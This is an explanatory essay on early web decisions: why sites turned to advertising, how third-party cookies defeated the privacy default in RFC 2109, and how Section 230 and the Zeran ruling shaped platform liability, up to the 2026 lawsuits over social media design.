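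AOL's experience supports Odlyzko. It had paid some publishers a share of its hourly charges, much as Minitel did. In December 1996 competition pushed it to a flat monthly fee, and the time its customers spent online roughly tripled over the next year. But AOL no longer earned anything from an extra hour of reading, so it stopped paying publishers that share and turned to advertising.

These arguments against charging by the page don't rule out subscriptions or bundles. By late 2025, for example, about 280 million of Spotify's roughly 710 million users were paying for the ad-free version of its music service.

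### How Tripod chose advertising

In the 1990s, Ethan Zuckerman worked for Tripod, which hosted people's home pages. In *The Internet's Original Sin*, a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic*, he recalled that Tripod had tried to earn money from subscriptions, T-shirts, commissions on mutual funds and a magazine bundled with textbooks, but that investors backed it because of advertising. When a car company complained that its banner had appeared on a sexually explicit page, Zuckerman helped invent the pop-up ad by writing code to show the advertisement in a separate window.

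Ethan Zuckerman apologised for the pop-up ad, but he thought the web's dependence on advertising was far worse. MIT News quotes him calling the web's "fallen state" "a direct, if unintentional, consequence" of choosing that model. In WUWM's radio interview *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'*, he said that a new company funded by advertising has to persuade investors that it will find out even more about its users than Facebook does. He suggested subscriptions, micropayments and donations instead, and said he would happily pay $5 a year for Twitter.

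Twitter's revenue in 2014 was about $1.4 billion, or just under $5 for each of its 288 million monthly users. So Zuckerman's price was about right, but only if everyone paid. If one user in twenty had paid, each would have had to pay nearly $100 to bring in the same revenue.

In the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". On their prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how telephones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine paid by phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. Their warning was about slanted results, not tracking. Google began selling advertisements two years later.

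### What free services are worth to their users

The best defence of advertising, as Zuckerman acknowledged, is that it lets people who cannot pay use the same service as people who can. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific. Advertisers who wanted to reach rich customers were in effect subsidising everyone else. Even a tiny fee can exclude people. WhatsApp once charged some users a dollar a year and dropped the fee in 2016, partly because many of them had no bank card. But it had already attracted hundreds of millions of users while it charged the fee, so a very cheap service could reach many people without advertisements.

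*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people mind seeing ads on Facebook. For years, Facebook had shown no ads to a randomly chosen 0.5 per cent of its users. The researchers recruited 53,166 people from this group and from ordinary users, and measured how much money each would need to give up Facebook. Real payments depended on the answers, which gave people a reason to be honest. If the ads were a serious nuisance, people who did not see them should have demanded more, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The median person wanted $31.95 a month, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18, so the ads probably reduced Facebook's value to the median user by less than a tenth.

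More than half of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the "no ads" group still saw a few ads. A larger limitation is that the experiment removed ads from some people's screens but Facebook was still designed to sell them, so the results show little about the effects of collecting data or what Facebook would have been like with a different source of income. Collis noted in his slides that the study also left out the effects on advertisers and Facebook itself. Nils Wernerfelt, another of the researchers, told Pavlus, who was writing for Northwestern University's business school, that some firms close and prices rise when digital advertising becomes less effective.

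In November 2023 Meta gave Europeans the option of paying for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, at €9.99 a month on the web. It later cut the price to €5.99. Few people seem to have paid. On European sites that offer a choice between paying and being tracked, more than 99 per cent of visitors accept tracking, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that opposes the practice. This suggests that most people will not pay even modest fees while a free version is available. It does not show that they like being tracked, since noyb also cites surveys in which no more than a tenth of people say they want their data used for advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer a free version that used less personal data.

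### The case for building payment in

By 1995, there were other ways to pay for the web, and people already knew about some of the harm advertising could do. Broadcasters had long shaped programmes to suit their sponsors, so people could have foreseen that advertising would influence what websites published.

The third and fourth tests are harder to pass. Berners-Lee could reserve a code, but he had no bank, and strong encryption was still under export controls. A payment system would also have needed an organisation that already billed most users. In America, hundreds of internet providers did the billing, and they would have had to agree on how to count visits, catch cheats and divide the money. Even if they had, sites that charged by the page would probably have lost their readers to free ones. Dividing a share of the monthly internet bill among sites, as a music service divides royalties,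 would have had a better chance, but nobody seems to have proposed a detailed plan to the providers at the time. Leaving payment out looks regrettable, but it is hard to blame anyone for it. A web with payments built in would probably have carried plenty of advertising too.

### How a cookie builds a profile

HTTP handles each request independently of earlier ones. This keeps servers simple, but without a way to link requests, an online shop would lose the contents of a customer's basket when the customer opened another page. In 1994 Lou Montulli of Netscape solved this problem with the cookie, a short piece of text that a server sends to a browser and the browser returns with later requests. Montulli told Worth magazine that the other methods his team considered would have made it much easier to track people.

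A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, or to closely related ones, so a shop cannot read a newspaper's cookies. An advertising company gets round this by placing its advertisements on many sites. Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, describes the method, which works like this:

1. Someone opens an article on a news site. The page instructs the browser to fetch an advertisement from another company's server.
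2. The browser fetches it automatically. Its request includes the address of the article.
3. The advertising company sends back the picture with a cookie containing a number, say 58213. It records that 58213 read the article.
4. The next day, the same person visits a health site that uses the same advertising company. The browser requests an advertisement and sends the number 58213 along with the address of the health page.
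5. The company adds the health page to the record for 58213 and uses the whole record to choose an advertisement.

The cookie in step 3 is a third-party cookie, because it comes from a company other than the site the person chose to visit. At this point the company does not know who 58213 is. But if the person then buys something from a shop that shares its customer list, the company can attach a name to everything it has recorded. The web's designers had a harmless purpose in mind for the line that reveals the article's address. W3C explained that it would help a site find out which other pages linked to it.

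### The privacy default in RFC 2109

In December 1995 a small group of engineers, led by David Kristol of Bell Labs and including Montulli, began to write a proper standard for cookies. A Dutch participant, Koen Holtman, realised that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles of what people read, and persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. In February 1996 they added a rule against it. According to Kristol, they were barely aware of advertising networks. DoubleClick, which became the largest, had incorporated only the month before, and its name did not come up in their discussions until June.

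*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (RFC 2109; Kristol and Montulli, 1997) prohibited browsers from exchanging cookies with an unrelated site whose images appeared on a page. Browsers could let users override the rule, provided the option was off by default. Advertising companies could still have shown advertisements, but they would have had to choose them without knowing what else a person had read, unless that person had agreed to be tracked.

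The text of the standard was essentially finished after seven months, but approval and publication took another seven. By then the advertising networks had customers to protect. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick asked the engineers to drop the default, arguing that it amounted to a ban because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". He wanted the standard to explain the risk and leave the choice to browser makers. Hedlund (1997), who had kept the group's notes, called the request "deplorable" and answered that DoubleClick had built its business on a loophole the group had always meant to close. Yaron Goland of Microsoft sided with Merriman and said small sites needed the advertising income. The chairman ended the discussion after 69 messages in a week.

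The engineers kept their rule but had no power to enforce it. Netscape added a setting to block third-party cookies but left it off, and Microsoft also allowed them by default. Kristol thought this was hardly surprising. Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to websites, so the websites were their paying customers, and many of those wanted targeted advertising. The IETF's leadership then held up a revised standard for two years while it wrote a memo. The IETF published a draft of the memo, which described some uses of cookies as "believed to be harmful, and discouraged". The revised standard came out in October 2000 with much the same privacy rule, and the big browser makers ignored that too.

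Merriman was right about defaults. A 2001 study that Kristol cites found that people rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies across more than a billion page views. That figure includes cookies needed for shopping, but most users probably did not know they had a choice.

Montulli defended Netscape's decision in a 2013 blog post, although he had co-written the rule that Netscape ignored. He argued that if browsers had blocked third-party cookies, advertising companies would have found another way to track people. Users could at least see and delete cookies, and governments could regulate the large companies that set them.

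### Would the default have protected anyone?

Later events partly support Montulli. Apple's Safari browser has blocked most third-party cookies by default since 2003. Google used a workaround to set them anyway, and in 2012 paid a $22.5 million penalty for misleading Safari users about this. Other companies learned to recognise a computer by its combination of screen size, fonts and software, which users cannot delete as they can a cookie. During the drafting of RFC 2109, Benjamin Franz had warned that a strict rule would drive sites towards methods harder to detect.

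Still, a default can make a large difference when a company with enough power enforces it. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Industry estimates suggest that only about a quarter to a third of users agreed. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, a loss it would not have expected if it could easily have tracked people by other means. Bo Bian and colleagues compared American postcodes and estimated that where the share of iPhone users was 10 per cent higher, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3 per cent after the change. This indirect evidence suggests that tracking does some harm beyond making people uneasy.

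Guy Aridor and colleagues found that Apple's rule also made Facebook's advertisements less effective, which hurt small online shops that relied on them to find customers. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for how it imposed the prompt on other companies.

Whether websites could have supported themselves without tracking depends on how much more a targeted advertisement earns. In 2019 Google switched off cookies for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers and found that revenue from those visitors fell by 52 per cent on average. Veronica Marotta and colleagues studied millions of advertisements at one American media company that same year, and estimated that a cookie raised revenue by only about 4 per cent. Google's figure probably overstates how much revenue would fall if nobody could be tracked, because advertisers in its experiment could spend their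 money on visitors who still had cookies.

Of the three decisions, this one comes closest to an avoidable error. The alternative was already in the standard, and the engineers had described the harm before the industry that would cause it had taken shape. Changing the default would have taken almost no programming. It would have annoyed the browser makers' customers, but American companies spent less than $300 million on internet advertising in 1996, so most of the business that later depended on tracking did not yet exist. In defence of Netscape and Microsoft, nobody could yet point to a real case of abuse, and Kristol admitted at the time that he knew of none.

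The default would have made tracking less reliable and harder to present as normal, though it would not have ended it, and advertising companies would have had to offer people something for their consent. The change is much harder to make now. In 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser, by then the most popular, would phase out third-party cookies. It postponed this several times and gave up in 2024. Britain's competition regulator had objected that blocking the cookies might strengthen Google against smaller advertising companies, since Google could still learn a great deal from its own services.

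### Washington leaves privacy to industry

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which some people now propose as a model for AI policy. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, set out five principles, the first of which was that the private sector should lead. The administration asked companies to protect privacy through voluntary codes and reserved the right to reconsider if they did not.

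*Profit over Privacy* (Crain 2021), a history of online advertising, argues that this policy left advertising companies free to build their businesses on hidden surveillance. The policy was easier to defend in 1997 than Crain allows, because online commerce was small and changing quickly, and officials did not know which practices would last. Collingridge would have approved of a decision that the government could correct later, but the government had to be willing to act once it had the evidence.

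In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85 per cent collected personal information, while only 14 per cent told visitors anything about what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year protecting children under 13. For everyone else, the FTC decided to give voluntary codes more time.

Meanwhile advertisers were asking for more data. By 1998 fewer than 1 per cent of people who saw a banner clicked on it, and at a conference that summer big companies such as Procter & Gamble demanded better proof that online advertising worked. According to Crain, DoubleClick grew from about thirty publishers in 1996 to 570, representing thousands of sites, by the end of 1998. In 1999 it responded to advertisers' demands with Boomerang, which showed people advertisements on other sites for products they had looked at earlier.

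In 1999 DoubleClick also bought Abacus Direct, which held the names, addresses and catalogue purchases of most American households. DoubleClick had promised that its profiles were anonymous, but it changed its privacy policy so that it could combine them with Abacus's records. Newspapers reported the plan in January 2000, privacy groups complained to the FTC, and the share price fell. In March DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said that he had made a mistake and would not combine the data until government and industry agreed on standards. The FTC closed its investigation in January 2001 without finding that DoubleClick had broken its promises.

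By then the commission had changed its mind about voluntary codes. In May 2000 it reported that only 20 per cent of a random sample of sites met its four standards at least partly. The standards called for sites to tell people what they collect, give them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure. Among the busiest sites, 42 per cent met the standards at least partly, and 78 per cent allowed third-party cookies. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

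Congress did not pass an online privacy law, and the FTC withdrew its support for one after the Bush administration took office. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for a general law. He pointed out that banks had just sent out huge numbers of legally required privacy notices that hardly anyone understood. He also saw no reason to regulate websites but not the catalogues and shops that collected the same data, and he promised to assign more staff to enforcing existing law. A Senate committee approved an online privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

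### What a law in 2000 could have done

The FTC had proposed a privacy law, the DoubleClick dispute had shown the danger, and Congress had the authority to act. But it was unclear how much a law would cost the industry. Internet shares had just collapsed, and many advertising companies were struggling. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker later studied Europe's privacy rules of the early 2000s, using survey answers from about three million people, and found that banner advertisements there lost about 65 per cent of their effect on people's stated intention to buy. Plain advertisements on general-interest sites lost the most, because they had little besides targeting to make them relevant. A strict American law would therefore probably have cost some publishers money.

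A law might not have worked either. Europe had required a legal basis for using personal data since 1995, but enforcement was weak and the same American companies tracked Europeans anyway. Later rules led to consent banners that most people dismiss. The American law on children's data led many sites to ban children under 13, who often lied about their age. The FTC reached a $170 million settlement with Google over tracking children on YouTube only in 2019.

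However, an American law in 2000 would have applied to the companies in their home country, when advertising did not depend on profiles. Google chose its first advertisements from the words in a search, so someone who searched for Yellowstone saw advertisements for campsites, whatever else they had been reading. Crain points out that Google made a profit soon after it began selling these advertisements. In the mid-2000s search accounted for more than 40 per cent of spending on web advertising, compared with about 30 per cent for targeted banners.

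Growth in search advertising slowed, and Facebook began selling advertisements based on people's profiles. Google completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick in March 2008. A year later it started choosing advertisements based on the sites a person had visited, and it turned the feature on for everyone by default. When reporters asked why it did not seek people's permission first, a spokesperson replied that doing so "goes against the economic model of the internet". An early law requiring consent would have bound Google, Facebook and DoubleClick, so none would have lost business to a less scrupulous American rival by obeying it. That makes Congress's inaction after May 2000 harder to excuse than the 1997 Framework, even if the law would have needed years of revision.

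## Section 230 and the liability rules it replaced

Congress never passed a general privacy law for the web, but in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a service for what people post or send through it. Before 1996, judges had to decide such cases using rules made for newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies.

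### One false post under three rules

Suppose an anonymous user of an online bulletin board falsely writes that Ruth Hale, a baker, knowingly sells bread contaminated with rat poison. Hale hears about the post and complains to the company that runs the board, but the company leaves the post up. She can sue the author if she can identify him. Whether she can also sue the company depends on which older kind of business a judge thinks it resembles.

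| Rule | Traditional example | Before Hale complains | After she complains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Newspaper | Liable, if it was at least careless about the truth | Liable |
| Distributor | Bookshop or library | Not liable, unless it had reason to know | Liable |
| Conduit | Telephone company | Not liable | Usually not liable |

The rules differ mainly because the businesses know different amounts about what they carry. An editor reads a letter before printing it. A bookseller cannot read every book in the shop, and in 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not jail a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if he did not know what was in it. The court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise sell only the books they had inspected. A telephone company connects calls without listening to them. In 1974 New York's highest court held that a telephone company was not liable for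 a customer's defamatory recordings, even though it knew he was playing them to anyone who called his number.

A bulletin board has something in common with all three because it passes on messages instantly, stores them for anyone to read, and lets its operator delete them.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

The first important case, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), concerned a newsletter called Rumorville, which CompuServe's subscribers could read in a forum run by an outside contractor. Rumorville called a competing newsletter a "start-up scam", and the competitor sued. Rumorville's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The federal judge compared CompuServe to a library and treated it as a distributor. CompuServe won because nobody had shown that it knew or should have known about the statements.

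In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, and its president of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families and had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. In May 1995 a New York trial judge decided that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, although its users posted about 60,000 messages a day. The accusations were broadly right, since Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud.

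The two rulings made companies legally safer if they did not moderate. CompuServe won partly because it had not reviewed what it carried, while Prodigy lost because it had tried to keep its boards decent. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, used both services and thought CompuServe's lack of controls would only get worse. In *Section 230*, his history of the law, he calls the rulings' effect a "perverse incentive".

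That description is fair, although Cox somewhat overstates the protection CompuServe had won. As a distributor, CompuServe would still have been liable if it had ignored a complaint. The Prodigy ruling came from a trial court and bound no other judge. Prodigy and Stratton Oakmont ended their dispute that autumn, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

### Exon's bill and Cox and Wyden's answer

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, was instead worried about children seeing pornography. In February 1995 he introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to post anything "indecent" where someone under 18 could see it. The original bill also applied to companies that merely transmitted the material. Exon collected hundreds of lewd pictures from the internet in a blue binder and showed them to colleagues on the Senate floor. On 14 June the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add an amended version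 to a large telecommunications bill. According to Cox, more than half of the senators did not have an email address that day.

Cox and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced their alternative in the House on 30 June. They wanted parents to use filtering software, and they wanted companies to be able to moderate without fear of being sued for it. Nobody spoke against the proposal, and the House added it to its own telecommunications bill on 4 August by 420 votes to 4.

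The House and Senate then had to agree on a single text. Senators did not want to explain why they had changed their minds about pornography, so the negotiators kept both proposals. President Clinton signed the combined law on 8 February 1996. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban on indecent material because it suppressed speech that adults had a right to exchange. Cox and Wyden's section survived. It is still known as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the name of the Exon proposal they had written it to oppose.

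Section 230 has two main protections. First, nobody who runs or uses an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Second, a service is not liable for removing material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable, or for giving people tools to filter it. The second protection applies even to material that the First Amendment would stop the government from banning.

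Neither protection applies to federal crimes, copyright and other intellectual property, or the privacy of communications. A service is also responsible for anything it helps to create. For example, Roommates.com required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the site could be sued over those questions but not over what users wrote in a blank comments box.

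### *Zeran v. America Online*

Section 230's 1996 text settled the Prodigy problem but did not mention distributors, so a court had to decide whether knowing about a harmful post made a company liable for it.

On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with slogans joking about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to ring "Ken" and gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* recounts that Zeran called AOL repeatedly over four days while the abuse continued. More advertisements appeared with the same number, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He ran his business from that number, so he could not easily change it.

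Zeran sued AOL in 1996 for being slow to remove the messages, failing to screen for new ones and refusing to post a retraction. His lawyers argued that Section 230 had abolished only a publisher's liability, so AOL still had a distributor's duty to act on a complaint. Wilkinson (1997), writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Virginia, rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online*.

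His textual argument was that defamation law already treated a distributor who knowingly passes on a libel as a kind of publisher, so if AOL could not be treated as a publisher, it could not be treated as a distributor either. He also had practical objections to distributor liability. A company with millions of messages would have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgement. It could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would usually take it down. People who disliked a post would have "a no-cost means to create the basis for future lawsuits". A company that screened its boards would learn about more bad posts, which would increase its liability and once again discourage screening.

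Under this reading, Hale could not sue the company that ran the bulletin board, even after she complained. The company would have a telephone company's protection and an editor's freedom to choose what to carry. Courts almost everywhere followed Wilkinson. The California Supreme Court did so in 2006 but called some of the consequences troubling.

Critics have attacked the ruling ever since. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticizes Wilkinson for finding a broad free-speech purpose in a law Congress had written to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known textual objection in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear an unrelated case about Section 230. He pointed out that lawyers had long distinguished publishers from distributors, and that another part of the same 1996 act punished people who knowingly displayed certain material to children. He thought it would be odd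 for Congress to impose liability for knowledge in one part of the act and silently abolish it in another. Thomas did not say how he would decide the question, and he has since urged the court to take a suitable case.

Thomas's argument about the word "publisher" is strong, but Congress also gave Wilkinson's reading some support. One of the section's stated aims was to keep the market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In 2002 a House committee wrote that courts had interpreted the section correctly, and cited two decisions that relied on *Zeran*. The text probably allows either reading.

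### What happened to people who complained elsewhere

England adopted the rule Zeran had wanted. Its Defamation Act of 1996 protected internet providers only if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were helping to publish a libel. In January 1997 someone forged an obscene message in the name of Laurence Godfrey, a physicist. Godfrey notified the provider, Demon Internet, but it left the message up until it expired about ten days later. A judge ruled in 1999 that Demon had lost the Act's protection. Demon settled the next year, paying Godfrey £15,000 and legal costs of more than £200,000.

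In the United States, Congress adopted a similar rule for copyright in October 1998, less than a year after *Zeran*. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a service that hosts users' files if it follows a set procedure, called notice and takedown:

1. The copyright owner sends a signed notice identifying the work and the file that copies it.
2. The service removes the file promptly and tells the user who posted it.
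3. The user can send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, saying that the removal was a mistake.
4. The service restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner has gone to court.

The service must also close the accounts of people who repeatedly infringe copyright. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a file as infringing can be sued, although few people have won such cases.

The European Union's e-commerce directive, adopted in June 2000, covered all kinds of illegal content. A hosting company kept its immunity if it did not know about the material or removed it quickly after finding out. Governments could not require companies to monitor everything their users posted. But the directive did not include a procedure like the American one for copyright, so most countries gave users no guaranteed way to answer a complaint. It also left some of the Prodigy problem unsolved,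 since a company that looked for illegal posts could acquire the knowledge that made it liable. Europe added an explicit protection for voluntary moderation only in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which also requires companies to explain removals and let users challenge them.

Removing a post promptly did not always protect the company either. Delfi, an Estonian news site, took down abusive comments the day it received a complaint. Estonian courts still held it responsible as a publisher and ordered it to pay €320. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that result in 2015.

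### Would *Stratton Oakmont* have lasted?

New York's courts returned to the subject in *Lunney v. Prodigy*. In 1994 an impostor opened Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a 15-year-old Boy Scout, and used them to send a scoutmaster obscene threats and to post vulgar messages. In December 1999 the state's highest court dismissed Lunney's case under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. It compared Prodigy's role in email to a telephone company's. It also saw no reason to treat Prodigy as the publisher of bulletin board messages it had not edited, and thought it unreasonable to expect the company to examine every message.

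*Lunney* suggests that the 1995 ruling against Prodigy would not have survived for long in New York. But the judges left open what would happen if an operator did edit messages, and they already knew that Congress had rejected the Prodigy ruling. The case also took five years, and other states could have chosen different rules. The decision would not have helped someone in Zeran's position either, since nobody showed that Prodigy had ignored complaints about the impostor.

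### What the protection did for investment

Defenders of Section 230 often credit it with the success of American internet companies. In 2019 the Copia Institute, a think tank, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, published a comparison of American and European firms that depended on users' content. The American firms were about five times as likely to raise more than $10 million. But American start-ups also had more venture capital, a larger single-language market and investors with more experience of software, and the comparison cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of these advantages.

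A copyright case provides a better test of whether legal risk affects investment. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Cablevision, a cable company, could let customers record programmes on the company's computers without infringing copyright. In an industry-funded study, Josh Lerner of Harvard compared American and European investment in online storage and computing before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought American companies between $728 million and $1.3 billion in extra investment over two and a half years. This supports the claim that investors care about legal risk, although the ruling concerned a different kind of liability and Lerner assumed that investment in the two markets would otherwise have followed the same trend.

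Cox defends Section 230 by pointing to the number of people who depend on users' posts. Without it, he writes, Yelp could face lawsuits over negative restaurant reviews. Europeans also read online reviews and watch YouTube, under a rule that requires sites to remove content after notice, so user-made content can survive with weaker protection than Section 230 gives. But many of the services Europeans use grew large in America first, and a start-up might have found the European rule harder to comply with than Google did.

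### Do notice rules remove too much?

Some direct evidence supports Wilkinson's prediction that companies would remove lawful posts. In the early 2000s, researchers at Oxford put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859, on a British provider's server. They then used a free email account to complain, in the name of an invented "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation", that it infringed copyright. The provider removed it almost at once. An American provider asked for the formal statement the law required, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint further. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom ran a similar test with an out-of-copyright text at ten providers, and seven took it down.

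These were small tests of companies with little reason to defend a customer. In 2016, Jennifer Urban and colleagues published a larger study of a sample drawn from 108 million copyright takedown requests, mostly to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent targeted material that plainly did not match the work in question, and nearly 30 per cent raised some doubt about their validity. The study counted doubtful requests, so it does not show how many lawful pages disappeared.

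Large companies do not always delete a post to be safe when someone reports it. From 2018 Germany threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts. In the first half of that year YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the items people reported under the law, and Facebook about 21 per cent. The figures do not show how many of those decisions were correct. Companies of their size can pay people to check complaints, while a volunteer who runs a forum will usually find it easier to delete the post.

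### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

Congress has cut back Section 230 substantially only once, in response to Backpage, a classified ad site that carried ads for prostitution, including some that offered children. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a lawsuit by three young women whom traffickers had advertised there. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had deleted words such as "teenage" from ads before publishing them, which hid evidence of a crime. Cox thinks courts were too generous to sites like this, because the section was never meant to protect a company that helps develop illegal content.

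Congress responded with FOSTA, which took effect in April 2018. It let victims bring certain civil claims, let states prosecute, and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. The FBI had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked.

In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new crime only once. They had succeeded with older laws on racketeering and money laundering. No victim had yet won damages under the provision the auditors examined. The auditors also found that investigations had become harder because sites had moved abroad and the trade had spread across more platforms.

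Meanwhile Craigslist had closed its personals section, saying it could not risk its other services. In a 2020 survey of about 100 sex workers by the group Hacking//Hustling, nearly three-quarters said the law had made their income less stable. The group opposed FOSTA, and the respondents were not a random sample. The audit covered only three years, and some victims' lawsuits have since advanced further in court. Still, the early record suggests FOSTA quickly harmed lawful users and gave prosecutors little they needed.

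### The defence and the critics' case

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in a 2019 essay that Section 230's main value is procedural. The First Amendment would defeat many of the same lawsuits, but often only after the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, whereas Section 230 often lets a judge end the case at the start. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, has estimated that an early request for dismissal costs between $15,000 and $80,000, and that a case can cost more than $500,000 by the end of evidence-gathering. A small site may therefore remove a post because it cannot afford a lawsuit, even one it expects to win.

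Critics answer that the saving harms people like Matthew Herrick. Starting in 2016, a former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, many of them expecting violent sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. He sued the company, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, largely under Section 230. The law let him sue the impersonator, but suing the person responsible is often useless because the internet has no common way to prove who someone is. Zeran never learned who wrote the T-shirt advertisements, and he blamed AOL for keeping poor records.

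Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed in 2017 that companies should keep their protection only if they take reasonable steps against illegal uses of their services. This condition would apply to Grindr without requiring it to check every message. Goldman objects to such proposals because courts would need evidence, and often a jury, to decide what is "reasonable", so even companies that had behaved well could no longer get a lawsuit dismissed quickly. Large companies can also afford the moderation systems that courts would come to expect. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, endorsed a version of conditional protection in 2021, when Facebook already employed thousands of moderators.

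Both American parties have attacked Section 230, for opposite reasons. During the 2020 campaign Joe Biden called for its repeal because Facebook would not remove a false advertisement about him, while the Trump administration objected that companies removed too much. Repeal would do little to address the Trump administration's complaint, because the First Amendment also protects a private company's choice of what to publish.

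### Lawsuits about design

Plaintiffs have recently made more progress by suing over how companies design their products. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed two families to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour. The court reasoned that Snap could have fixed the filter without checking anything its users posted.

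The same theory is harder to apply to a feed, because a feed without posts would not attract anyone. In 2024 a different federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other courts have treated recommendations as a normal part of publishing. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in a 2023 case but decided that case on other grounds.

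On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman, identified as KGM, who began using their services as a child. A verdict against Meta in New Mexico had come the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). KGM blamed features such as endless scrolling and videos that start automatically. iHeart's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) puts the award at $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

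Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that other people's content had hooked KGM. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July. Meta's argument is more convincing for the choice of which posts to show than for a notification sent in the middle of the night, which the company could stop without removing or changing any posts.

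About 2,400 similar lawsuits were pending in federal court in August, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that Section 230 barred claims about some of the disputed features. Meta wanted the Ninth Circuit to review her decision before any trial. Appeals normally have to wait until a case ends, but defendants who have a right not to be tried at all can appeal earlier.

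On 10 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but not immunity from suit, which would let them avoid trial. Meta relied on a sentence in the statute that says "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law. The judges answered that the negotiators who added this sentence in 1996 had listed it among "minor modifications", and were unlikely to have described a right to avoid trial that way. They also pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. They did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about design.

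The digital-rights group EFF called the result absurd, quoting a 2008 decision by a larger panel of the same court that said the section must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling. EFF is right that a small site that loses an early motion may now have to pay for a whole trial before it can appeal. But trial judges can still dismiss cases at the start and can give a defendant permission to appeal early, so most of the saving that Goldman describes remains.

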